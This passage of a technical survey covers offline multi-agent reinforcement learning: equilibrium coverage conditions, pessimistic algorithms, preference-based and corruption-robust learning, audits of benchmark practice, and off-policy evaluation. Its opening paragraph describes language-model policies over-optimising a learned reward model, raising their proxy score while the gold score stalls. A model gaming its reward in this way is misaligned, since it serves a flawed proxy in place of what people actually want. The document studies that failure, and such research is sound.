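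*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a direct test that language-model researchers use for over-optimised rewards. A large "gold" reward model supplies the preferences in place of people, and a smaller model learns from them. As a policy optimises the smaller model, its score under that model almost always rises, but its gold score improves only at first.

### Games in which interests differ

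The agents' interests may also conflict, as when two companies' robots compete for the same loading dock. Each agent then has its own reward, and the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. The *Nash gap* measures how far a joint policy π is from one:

Gap(π) = Σᵢ [ max Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ],

where Vᵢ is agent i's expected return and the maximum is over its alternative policies πᵢ′. If both robots at the doorway wait, each could gain 5 by going alone, so the gap is 10. A gap of zero does not mean that the agents are doing well. In the earlier game with three actions, both agents choosing A earns 5 and has a gap of zero, although both choosing C would earn 20.

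For a single agent, pessimism can recover a near-optimal policy from data that cover only the optimal policy. The same holds in principle for a team with a shared reward, since a central learner can treat the team as one agent. Such data are not enough when agents have opposing interests. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) illustrates this with a matrix game in which the first player picks a row and wants a high number, and the second picks a column and wants a low one.

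| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | Not in the log | 0.75 |

If the missing number is 0, the equilibrium is top left. The first player would fall from 0.25 to 0 by switching to the bottom row, and the second would lose 0.5 instead of 0.25 by switching to the right. If the missing number is 1, the first player should always choose the bottom row, and the equilibrium is bottom right.

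A log containing only the top-left cell would give no information about whether either player could gain by switching. The log here has three of the four cells, but Cui and Du proved that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below 0.25 in both versions of the game, however often the log repeats those three cells.

### Eleven joint actions out of 243

The missing cell matters because it shows what happens when one player departs from the equilibrium. *Unilateral coverage* requires the log to cover an equilibrium and every joint policy that differs from it in only one player's behaviour. To confirm that top left is an equilibrium, the log must include that cell, the one beside it and the one below it, but it doesn't have to include bottom right.

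With five agents and three actions each, an equilibrium in a single state is one joint action, and each agent can depart from it in two ways, so there are 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 joint actions to cover instead of 243. With ten agents, there are 21 instead of 59,049. CFCQL penalises these same single-agent changes, although its bound on lost return assumes that the log covers every action of every agent.

The count of 11 assumes that each agent always takes one fixed action. If each agent randomises between two of its three actions, the log has to cover 112 joint actions, and if each randomises among all three, all 243. In longer games, a player can deviate at every step, so the log must also cover the states those deviations lead to.

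Cui and Du measure coverage with a coefficient C. For each pair of a state and a joint action, they compare how often one of these joint policies reaches the pair with how often the pair appears in the log, and C is the largest such ratio. In the single-state example with fixed actions, C is 11 if the log is spread evenly over the 11 necessary joint actions and 243 if it is spread evenly over all 243 joint actions.

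They also proved that no weaker coverage condition is enough for every two-player zero-sum game, though particular games may need less. For instance, if a player already earns the highest possible reward, data on its alternatives are unnecessary. The condition is also hard to check in practice because doing so requires knowing the equilibrium, which the data were supposed to reveal. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the assumption circular for this reason.

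### Pessimism on behalf of each player

Cui and Du's algorithm, pessimistic Nash value iteration, works backwards from the last step of the game. In each state, it does the following:

1. Estimate the value of every joint action from the log.
2. Subtract a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of log entries, solve the resulting game, and keep the first player's strategy.
3. Add the margin to the original estimates instead, solve that game, and keep the second player's strategy.

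Both changes are pessimistic, because the second player wants low values. The margin is conservative. In a one-step game with two actions per player and a failure probability of 5%, it is 0.84 after 100 entries for a joint action, which is most of the reward range of 0 to 1. After 10,000 entries, it is 0.08.

If the three known cells have many entries, the algorithm sets the missing number to 0 for the first player, who picks the top row, and to 1 for the second player, who picks the right column. Together they choose the top-right cell, which has a gap of 0.5 in both versions of the game. Pessimism gives each player a strategy with a known worst case, but it cannot make up for the missing data.

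With unilateral coverage, the gap shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of recorded episodes, so halving it takes four times as much data. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar guarantee for games whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Its margin is large for feature combinations that the log covers poorly. An unseen joint action can therefore have a reliable value estimate if the linear assumption is true and the action's features resemble those of logged actions.

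For more than two players, *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) applies the margin to a whole strategy instead of each joint action. Random errors at different joint actions partly cancel when a strategy mixes those actions, so a smaller margin is enough. The table compares the four algorithms. In it, A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players.

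| Algorithm | Game | Representation | Data needed grows with | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Nash value iteration | Two-player zero-sum | Table | A × B | Efficient |
| Pessimistic minimax value iteration | Two-player zero-sum | Linear | Number of features | Efficient |
| Strategy-wise margin, two players | Two-player zero-sum | Table | A + B | Efficient |
| Strategy-wise margin, any number of players | Any mix of interests | Table | Sum of all players' actions | May have to check every policy |

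For five robots with three actions each, the sum in the last row is 15, while the number of joint actions is 243. However, the amount of data also grows with C, which can itself grow with the number of joint actions. If ten such robots acted at random and the equilibrium is a single joint action, C equals the number of joint actions, 59,049.

The last algorithm chooses the policy with the smallest upper bound on the Nash gap. It calculates this bound from an optimistic value for each player's best deviation and a pessimistic value for the policy. Five robots in ten states have 3⁵⁰ deterministic joint policies, or about 7 × 10²³, not counting those that randomise. A much faster general method is unlikely, since even approximating a Nash equilibrium of a fully known game with several players is PPAD-hard, and researchers know of no efficient algorithm for such problems.

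Some recent work replaces pessimism with a penalty on each player's KL divergence from a reference policy. The equilibrium then changes only gradually with errors in the estimated rewards, and *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) uses this to bound the loss by the square of the error. With n samples, the error typically shrinks as 1/√n, so the bound shrinks as 1/n. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the bound tenfold instead of about threefold. But the players learn an equilibrium of the penalised game, which may not be an equilibrium of the original, and the result still assumes unilateral coverage.

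### Games with comparisons instead of rewards

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the coverage results to logs that contain each agent's preferences between pairs of recordings instead of rewards. The preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Covering only an equilibrium is again insufficient. If it were enough, one could convert an ordinary log of rewards into comparisons and solve games that Cui and Du had shown to be unsolvable from such data. Unilateral coverage is sufficient, but the algorithm in the proof is not computationally efficient.

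The comparisons also need coverage. If both recordings in every pair begin with the same manoeuvre, its reward cancels out and cannot be learned from the answers, however often the manoeuvre occurs in the log.

Some of the answers may also be wrong or malicious. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sees the entire dataset and can replace the recordings as well as the answers in a fraction ε of its entries. With 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1%, the attacker chooses which ten to falsify and how.

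Their algorithms first fit each agent's reward with a method that limits the influence of outlying entries. They then calculate optimistic and pessimistic values and pick the joint policy with the smallest estimated Nash gap. The guarantees apply to linear games with n agents and m comparisons. Leaving out other factors, they are:

- With *uniform coverage*, where the data cover every direction in the feature space, the gap is at most about nε + n/√m.
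- With unilateral coverage, it is at most about n√ε + n/√m, plus an optimisation error that shrinks with more computation.

At ε = 1%, the corruption term is therefore about 0.01n in the first case and 0.1n in the second. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce this term if the attacker can falsify the same share of them. Nobody has established whether √ε is the best possible rate under unilateral coverage.

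The omitted factors are large. The full bound for uniform coverage contains exp(H), where H is the number of steps in an episode, which is about 22,000 for ten steps. For unilateral coverage, the corruption term is proportional to H^(5/2) · n · d^(3/4) · √ε, where n is the number of agents, d is the number of features and ε is the corrupted share. With ten steps, five agents and 15 features, this is about 1,200 at ε = 1%, ignoring constants, while no gap in such a game can exceed about 390. The corrupted share would have to be below roughly 0.1% for the bound to be tighter than that maximum.

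Both of these algorithms have to search through all joint policies. To avoid this, Nika and colleagues settle for a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal may coordinate the agents. For example, a traffic light at the doorway could let each robot go first half the time without collisions. No agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal, but an agent might gain by disobeying a particular instruction after seeing it. A Nash equilibrium would rule out that gain. The robots would also need a shared signal after deployment.

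The algorithm finds such an equilibrium by having the agents play each stage of the estimated game repeatedly, shifting probability towards actions that did well in earlier rounds. The guarantee still contains √ε, plus an error that shrinks with more rounds. The running time includes the term (nd)^log(1/ε), which is far better than checking every policy but still grows quickly, squaring when ε falls from 1% to 0.01%. The paper contains no experiments.

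### A practical version with neural networks

Zhang and colleagues also built a method that they could run, which differs from the algorithm in their proof. One neural network learns the rewards from comparisons, and another learns the behaviour policy β by imitation. A value decomposition network then learns to maximise

r_std(s, a) + c · log β(a|s),

where r_std is the learned reward on a standardised scale and c sets the strength of the penalty on unusual actions. They limit the penalty term to a minimum of −10. At c = 10, every action with an estimated probability below 37% gets this maximum penalty, so the method cannot distinguish rare actions from absent ones.

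Their reward networks tended to concentrate the reward on a few steps, which makes value learning harder. To counter this, they added a term to the training loss that penalises the squared change in predicted reward between consecutive steps. If the predicted rewards over ten steps total 10, the penalty is 100 when the whole reward comes on the last step and 0 when it is spread evenly. The penalty is sensible when rewards change slowly, but it would blur a reward that arrives all at once, such as one for delivering a parcel.

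They tested the method on three particle tasks and Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents. They simulated preferences from the true returns instead of asking people. The table shows average returns for four datasets of equal size. "One weaker agent" means that all but one of the agents were experts.

| Recordings in the dataset | Cooperative Navigation | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
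| Equal parts expert, one weaker agent, partly trained and random | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| Half expert, a quarter one weaker agent, a quarter random | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| Three-quarters expert, a quarter random | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| All expert | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

In Reference, where each agent knows only the other's destination, adding random play was enough. In Overcooked, recordings with one weaker agent made the largest difference. Zhang and colleagues take these results as support for the theory of unilateral coverage, but the agents in these tasks share a goal, and the table measures their return, not their Nash gap. A simpler explanation is that the reward network needs comparisons between recordings of different quality. Comparing two expert recordings gives it little information about what makes play good, and in Reference the network trained on such comparisons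 failed to produce informative rewards. Plain imitation would presumably have scored far more than 3.4 on expert recordings of Overcooked.

The penalty on unusual actions was essential in some tasks. Without it, the return in Overcooked was 0, even with the most varied data. The smoothing term improved the return from −22.2 to −20.8 in Cooperative Navigation and from −21.9 to −18.9 in Reference, but the agents did slightly better without it in Overcooked and in a chase task.

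### Learning values directly from comparisons

Fitting a reward first and training agents on it afterwards gives errors two chances to enter. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, merge the two stages for teams with a shared goal. Their method rearranges the Bellman equation to express the reward through the team's values:

r(s, a) = Q_tot(s, a) − γ · E[ V_tot(s′) ].

With a discount factor of 0.9, a joint action worth 10 that leads to a state worth 10 implies a reward of 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. O-MAPL puts rewards calculated this way into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the values until they fit the comparisons. An extra term pulls the implied rewards towards 1, which stops them from growing without limit when the answers are unanimous.

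In O-MAPL, Q_tot and V_tot are weighted sums of the agents' values, and V_tot is a smooth maximum over logged actions, much as in OMIGA. Each agent imitates its logged actions with weights exp((Q_tot − V_tot)/T), where T is a temperature. O-MAPL can still learn a wrong reward, since every set of values implies some reward, but a policy that only reweights logged actions can exploit it less.

Bui and colleagues proved that the preference objective is concave in the agents' values and in the mixing weights, and they present this as a reason for stable training. The objective appears to be concave in each separately but not in both together, because it contains their product. The concavity also does not extend to the parameters of the neural networks that produce the values.

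A second theorem shows that the separately trained policies are jointly the best solution to the weighted imitation problem among policies that act independently. The agents can still mix conventions, as in the doorway example, if people like both successful arrangements equally.

Bui and colleagues used 2,000 pairs of recordings per StarCraft task and 1,000 per MuJoCo task. They knew of no human preference data for multi-agent tasks, so they generated labels in two ways. They used a simple rule to mark the recording from the better dataset as preferred, and for StarCraft they also had the language model GPT-4o judge each pair. The table gives win rates averaged over all 19 StarCraft tasks.

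| Method | Labels from the rule | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning of preferred recordings | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Reward model first, then OMIGA | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Values from comparisons, separately for each agent | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Values from comparisons, plain sum | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% |

The two-stage method did no better on average than imitating the preferred recordings. On the corridor map, with labels from the rule, it won 49% of battles, while imitation won 89%. Over-optimisation of the learned reward could produce this result, but win rates alone cannot confirm it. Most of O-MAPL's advantage over the two-stage method remains when a plain sum replaces the learned mixing weights, which add only about three points. Standard deviations on individual tasks often exceed 20 points. In MuJoCo, O-MAPL had a clear lead only on Hopper.

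The labels from GPT-4o improved every method's average, including behaviour cloning's. GPT-4o probably identified good recordings more accurately than the rule, which ranks even a poor recording from the better dataset above a good one from the worse dataset.

A method can score well without having learned the right reward. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found that even a trivial reward function led to good policies on many single-agent offline benchmarks. Retraining O-MAPL on randomly shuffled preference labels would show how much its win rates depend on the labels.

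## Re-testing published results

Published scores also depend on the baselines, the dataset and when training stops. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) examined how five papers from leading venues handled these choices. The papers introduced ICQ, OMAR, CFCQL, OMIGA and MADT, which trains a transformer on logged sequences of play.

### Faults in the comparisons

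All five papers report beating "multi-agent CQL", but they use that name for different algorithms. Pan and colleagues, for example, added the CQL penalty to MADDPG, while others combined it with value decomposition. Only Shao and colleagues released the full code for their version. Formanek and colleagues trained a MADDPG version and a QMIX version on medium data for three StarCraft maps. The MADDPG version did better on 8m (eight Marines a side) and the QMIX version on 5m_vs_6m, so a new method could beat one version and lose to the other.

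The five papers use 12 StarCraft maps in total, and no map appears in all five. Four papers base each result on five training runs and the fifth doesn't report the number of runs, although the usual recommendation is ten. The papers often call a method the best solely because it has the highest average, even where the error ranges overlap.

The length of training can also change which algorithm gets the higher return. On medium data for 8m, QMIX with a CQL penalty was ahead of behaviour cloning after 25,000 training steps, but by 50,000 steps its return had fallen and behaviour cloning was ahead. Over-optimisation would produce a return that rises and then falls, but Formanek and colleagues plotted only returns, and confirming the cause would also require the value estimates.

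### Simple baselines against published scores

Formanek and colleagues then trained four simple methods on the original papers' datasets and compared the results with the published scores. For discrete actions, they used behaviour cloning and independent Q-learning with a CQL penalty. In independent Q-learning, each agent learns Q-values from its own observations and actions, without a mixing network or the global state. For continuous actions, they used MADDPG with a CQL penalty, and independent actor-critic agents with a behaviour-cloning term.

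The link to ICQ's data was broken, the download of MADT's 62 datasets failed, and nobody had published OMAR's StarCraft data, so the comparison covers 47 datasets from the OMAR, CFCQL and OMIGA papers. On each dataset, Formanek and colleagues trained every suitable baseline ten times for a fixed number of updates and tested the final policy in 32 episodes. They did not tune the settings separately for each task.

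On 35 of the 47 datasets (74%), the better of two baselines matched or beat the best published score. A match apparently means that a t-test found no significant difference, which is easy to achieve when the published results vary widely over five runs. Picking the better baseline for each dataset also favours the baselines, but the published methods had the same advantage, since the published score came from whichever method had done best on that dataset.

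The success of independent Q-learning is informative because its critics never evaluate a joint action. Each robot in the aisle would learn three values per observation, so a pile-up missing from the log could not receive a falsely high value of its own. However, each agent averages over its teammates' past behaviour, as in the crate example. If this averaging does little harm on these benchmarks, the benchmarks may seldom require agents to change their behaviour together, as Liu et al. also suspected of StarCraft.

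### The proposed protocol

Formanek and colleagues recommend the following for future comparisons:

- Test on at least two or three environments with three or four tasks each, and include both good and mixed data.
- Use existing datasets where possible. Compare with at least three or four baselines, usually including behaviour cloning, and publish the code for any new baseline.
- Fix the number of training updates for each environment, and do not let test results influence training.
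- Train each method ten times, test it in 32 episodes, and report the final return with its standard deviation and a significance test.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 follow this advice only in part. Many meet the recommendations on tasks and baselines. *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, covers both versions of the StarCraft tasks and multi-agent MuJoCo, with four levels of data quality per task and ten baselines. Papers depart further from the protocol on repetition and tuning. Jin and Montana trained PLCQL only five times per dataset. Lee and colleagues used test results to choose settings, as did Kim and Sycara. Several papers also copy baseline scores from earlier papers, so a weak baseline from 2023 can still make a new method look good in 2026.

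### Same label, different data

A companion study, *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Formanek, Beyers and colleagues, 2026), surveyed the datasets in 13 papers. Most authors had generated their own, and only three papers gave the standard deviation of the returns. The dataset labels are also inconsistent. In ICQ's data, "medium" means an average return between 10 and 15, while in CFCQL's it refers to a partly trained policy.

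Formanek and colleagues took two datasets labelled "medium" for 5m_vs_6m and selected episodes from each so that the two selections had almost identical distributions of returns. They measured variety by *joint state-action coverage*, the number of distinct pairs of state and joint action divided by the total number of pairs.

| | From CFCQL's authors | From OG-MARL |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 12.05 | 12.05 |
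| Standard deviation of returns | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| Episodes | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Steps | 140,073 | 134,985 |
| Joint state-action coverage | 0.10 | 0.83 |

In the first dataset, 90% of the pairs repeat earlier ones, compared with 17% in the second. Independent Q-learning with a CQL penalty earned significantly different returns on the two datasets over ten runs.

This measure detects repetition, which is not quite the same as coverage. It counts only exact matches as repeats, so two positions a millimetre apart are treated as no less distinct than two at opposite ends of the aisle. OMIGA's datasets score almost 1, largely because their version of StarCraft gives each agent an observation up to four times as long as the standard one, which makes exact repeats rare.

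The return distribution also matters. In another experiment, five collections of StarCraft datasets had the same average return, 10, but standard deviations ranging from 0.5 to 6. On average, two algorithms performed best when the spread was intermediate.

These experiments show that a method's score depends on the dataset. The evidence that the ranking of methods also depends on it is less direct. Across 15 OG-MARL datasets, the rank correlation between joint state-action coverage and performance was 0.88 for BCQ, 0.19 for ICQ and −0.07 for the diffusion method DoF. BCQ would therefore probably compare less well with the other methods on repetitive data. However, with 15 datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and most of these datasets have similar coverage scores.

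Methods generally performed better on datasets with a higher average return. For nine methods on OMIGA's datasets, the correlations were between 0.71 and 0.92. On CFCQL's datasets, they were between −0.07 and 0.40, too low to be significant with 16 datasets. The two methods tested on all three collections performed slightly worse on more varied datasets. This may be misleading, because both did poorly on OMIGA's small datasets, which have high coverage scores because their observations are longer.

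### The OG-MARL repository

Off-the-Grid MARL (OG-MARL) is a public repository that stores datasets in one format, with shared code for loading them. It holds 88 datasets: 26 of its own and 62 from the papers that introduced OMAR, CFCQL, OMIGA and AlberDICE. They cover StarCraft, MuJoCo, the particle tasks and warehouse robots. The project's website, InstaDeep's *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Datasets and Baselines*, also lists datasets for train scheduling, and older ones for energy management with 17 agents and voltage control with six.

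The accompanying tools plot the returns in a dataset, calculate its joint state-action coverage, and cut or combine datasets to match a chosen distribution. They can show how much returns vary within a dataset labelled "good" or "medium". For the map 2s3z, Formanek, Beyers and colleagues (2024), in the first version of their study, list average returns of 18.3 for the good dataset and 12.6 for the medium one, but the best episode in the medium dataset had a return of 21.3, almost as high as the best in the good dataset, at 21.6. A method can therefore greatly exceed the medium dataset's average by finding and imitating its best episodes.

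Scores from different dataset collections can be incomparable even when the collections share a format. For example, Wang et al. and Shao et al. both provide data for 5m_vs_6m, but for incompatible versions of the game. Methods from 2025 still report results on different collections. DoF uses OG-MARL's own datasets, while ComaDICE uses OMIGA's.

### What tuning in the simulator hides

Researchers usually detect over-optimisation by running the policy, which is not allowed in the offline setting. In the 2024 audit, Formanek and colleagues report both the final return and the highest return during training. The table shows four of their results on OG-MARL data.

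| Method | Data | Final return | Highest return during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG with CQL | Four-agent Ant, poor | −1,464 | 967 |
| Independent actor-critic with imitation | Four-agent Ant, good | 267 | 978 |
| Independent actor-critic with imitation | Two-agent HalfCheetah, good | 5,412 | 5,734 |
| Behaviour cloning | 5m_vs_6m, medium | 10.9 | 14.2 |

A researcher who tests the policy throughout training and keeps the best version could report 967 for the first method. Someone with only the log, who trained for the same number of updates, would deploy the policy that earns −1,464. (In two other rows of the audit's table, the highest return is below the final one, so the two columns may come from different runs.)

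Part of the gap between best and final results can come from noise. Behaviour cloning also shows this gap, even though it has no value estimate to over-optimise. Suppose 20 settings all produce policies that win exactly half their battles, and a researcher tests each policy in 32 battles. On average, the best of them will appear to win about two-thirds of its battles. Testing the chosen policy again in fresh battles removes this bias, but the researcher has still used the simulator to choose it.

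Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that many single-agent papers tune extensively in the target environment without reporting how much. They propose counting the test episodes used for tuning. Each method must specify a range for each hyperparameter and use the same ranges for every dataset. They train 20 policies with hyperparameters drawn from these ranges, then repeatedly sample eight of the policies and simulate the search for the best one. Each test runs a policy for one episode and records its return. A *bandit* algorithm chooses which policy to test next, favouring those that have done well or have had few tests. They then plot the selected policy's true average return against the number of test episodes.

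An operator who can run 20 trials could read the expected performance at 20 from this curve. With no trials and no other guidance, the operator can only pick settings at random, so the relevant score is the average over the range. Published tables usually give a score from the end of the curve with many trials, without saying how many were run.

### Estimating performance from the log

One substitute for testing is the critic's own estimate. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on bus timing, ranks policies by the critic's average value at the end of training, then checks each in 100 simulated episodes. This ranking is risky when the critic may be wrong. In the warehouse example, it would place reversing above single file. An operator who used it to choose CQL's α would tend to pick a weak penalty, because a stronger one lowers the critic's values.

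*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. The standard form, importance sampling, multiplies each logged episode's total reward by

π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_H|s_H)/β(a_H|s_H)

and averages over episodes, where H is the number of steps. If the log covers everything the new policy might do and β is known, the estimate is correct on average. But *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) explains that its variance can grow exponentially with H. In a team, the agents' ratios multiply as well, as *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets* (2022) points out.

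Suppose that in the log, each of five robots took a certain action 90% of the time, independently of the others, and that each now always takes that action. Over ten steps, the new team makes 50 choices, and about one logged episode in 194 matches all of them. Every other episode gets a weight of zero. If each robot had taken its action only half the time in the log, about one episode in 10¹⁵ would match.

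Using only one agent's ratio avoids this problem but ignores the effect of its teammates. In the doorway log, exactly one robot goes each time, and the reward is 5 whenever the first robot goes. For a policy under which both robots go, an estimate based on the first robot's ratio alone would be 5, although the true value is −10. The 2022 study of two-sided markets proposes a compromise in which the ratio depends on the agent and a summary of its neighbours. This reduces the variance, but is accurate only if the summary captures how the agents affect one another.

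Another approach, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a separate critic for a fixed policy. Because the policy is fixed, it cannot keep moving towards that critic's errors. But the critic must still estimate the value of the policy's next actions, including any missing from the log. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that these estimates can rank settings, but that in earlier tests they were substantially too high in several domains, with no principled way to tell when to trust them. Fitted Q-evaluation also has its own settings, which researchers tuned online.

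Off-policy evaluation can replace some trial runs when the data is varied and the candidate policies stay close to it, but finding out what happens when several robots do something together for the first time still requires a trial.

### Generalising to unseen tasks

A deployed team may also face a task that differs from the one in its logged data. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that offline methods often fail with new combinations of agents or changing dynamics. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (September 2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 28 training tasks and 34 held-out tasks from four environments. In the warehouse environment, the training tasks had up to eight robots and the held-out tasks had 16 or 32.

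The data came from different stages of online training, so they mix good and bad play. Hidaoui and colleagues compared three objectives for training the same network, which chooses the agents' actions one after another. The objectives were behaviour cloning, CQL and Oryx, a version of ICQ for this kind of network. InstaDeep's *Oryx* (2025) describes the method as scaling to 50 agents.

The table gives the average return on the test tasks as a share of the highest return during online data collection for the same task.

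| Environment | Oryx | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | 0.587 | 0.620 | 0.415 |
| Foraging | 0.803 | 0.562 | 0.797 |
| Connecting points on a grid | 0.852 | 0.668 | 0.775 |
| Simplified StarCraft | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Combined | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.718 |

An offline method had the highest score in every environment, but the leads in foraging and StarCraft were negligible. Overall, Oryx beat behaviour cloning by 0.034, about one standard error of the difference, and CQL did worse than behaviour cloning. The clearest gain was with warehouse robots, whose data varied most in quality. This fits the usual finding that value-based methods benefit from mixed data. The grid task result fits less well, since Oryx had a clear lead there even though most of the data came from expert play.

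The number of training tasks mattered more than the choice of objective. Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied performance on unseen tasks by 3.2 on average, and the factor ranged from 1.3 in foraging to 5.4 with warehouse robots. More data from the same warehouse tasks improved performance on those tasks but helped little on new ones. Larger networks improved performance on both kinds of task.

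Hidaoui and colleagues also bound the return that a policy loses on a new task compared with the best policy. The loss is at most

ε + 2L · d,

where ε is the largest loss on any training task, d is the distance to the most similar training task, and L measures how quickly returns change with that distance. More varied tasks reduce d. The bound takes ε as given, however, and over-optimisation on the training tasks would increase it without any warning in the log.

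Formanek co-wrote the study, but its protocol is looser than the audit's. Each result comes from three training runs. Hidaoui and colleagues used simulator tests to select the best-performing version from each run, then retested it in 320 fresh episodes, which removes the bias from picking a lucky score. But a method whose performance collapsed late in training could still look as good as one that stayed stable. The networks also need central control, because each agent's choice depends on the choices already made by others.

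### Wireless networks

Researchers have tried offline methods outside games and robotics, but the two wireless studies from 2026 ran entirely in simulation. In *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for 6G Communications*, Eldeeb and Alves (2026) simulated four access points serving 24 moving users, and three drones collecting data from 15 devices. In both cases, CQL with centralised training outperformed independent CQL and BCQ. In the drone task, ordinary Q-learning networks without a conservative penalty did worse than fixed routes or random flight at keeping data fresh and power use low together.

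The datasets for these two tasks were 20% samples of the experience from online training in the same simulators. The experiments therefore test learning from a limited log, but creating that log required the online training that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

*XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing* (Eldeeb, Chergui and Debbah, 2026) used random data instead. Network slicing divides one physical network into virtual networks for different services. In the simulation, three slices share a server that can perform 40 billion processor cycles per second, and each requests one of seven amounts between 1 and 30 billion. This gives 343 joint actions, so each appears about 29 times in a log of 10,000 random steps. If the choices are uniform, about 60% of the joint requests exceed the server's capacity. Unlike a log of expert play, this one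 contains many examples of conflicts.

Eldeeb and colleagues' method, X-CODE, adds a CQL penalty to a plain sum of the agents' values. It also changes the logged rewards, adding a bonus when a few input features account for most of the critic's estimate. They acknowledge that this bonus can change which policy is best. X-CODE had shorter delays than CFCQL and QMIX, and its requests never exceeded the server's capacity in the test episodes. CFCQL and QMIX were too cautious, avoiding conflicts by requesting too little.

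The strength of the penalty, α, affected X-CODE as expected. Some delays were much longer with α = 0, results were best with α = 1, and they were slightly worse with α = 10. Eldeeb and colleagues report this test only for X-CODE, so a different α might have made CFCQL less cautious. They also compared the values of α by running the policies in the simulator.
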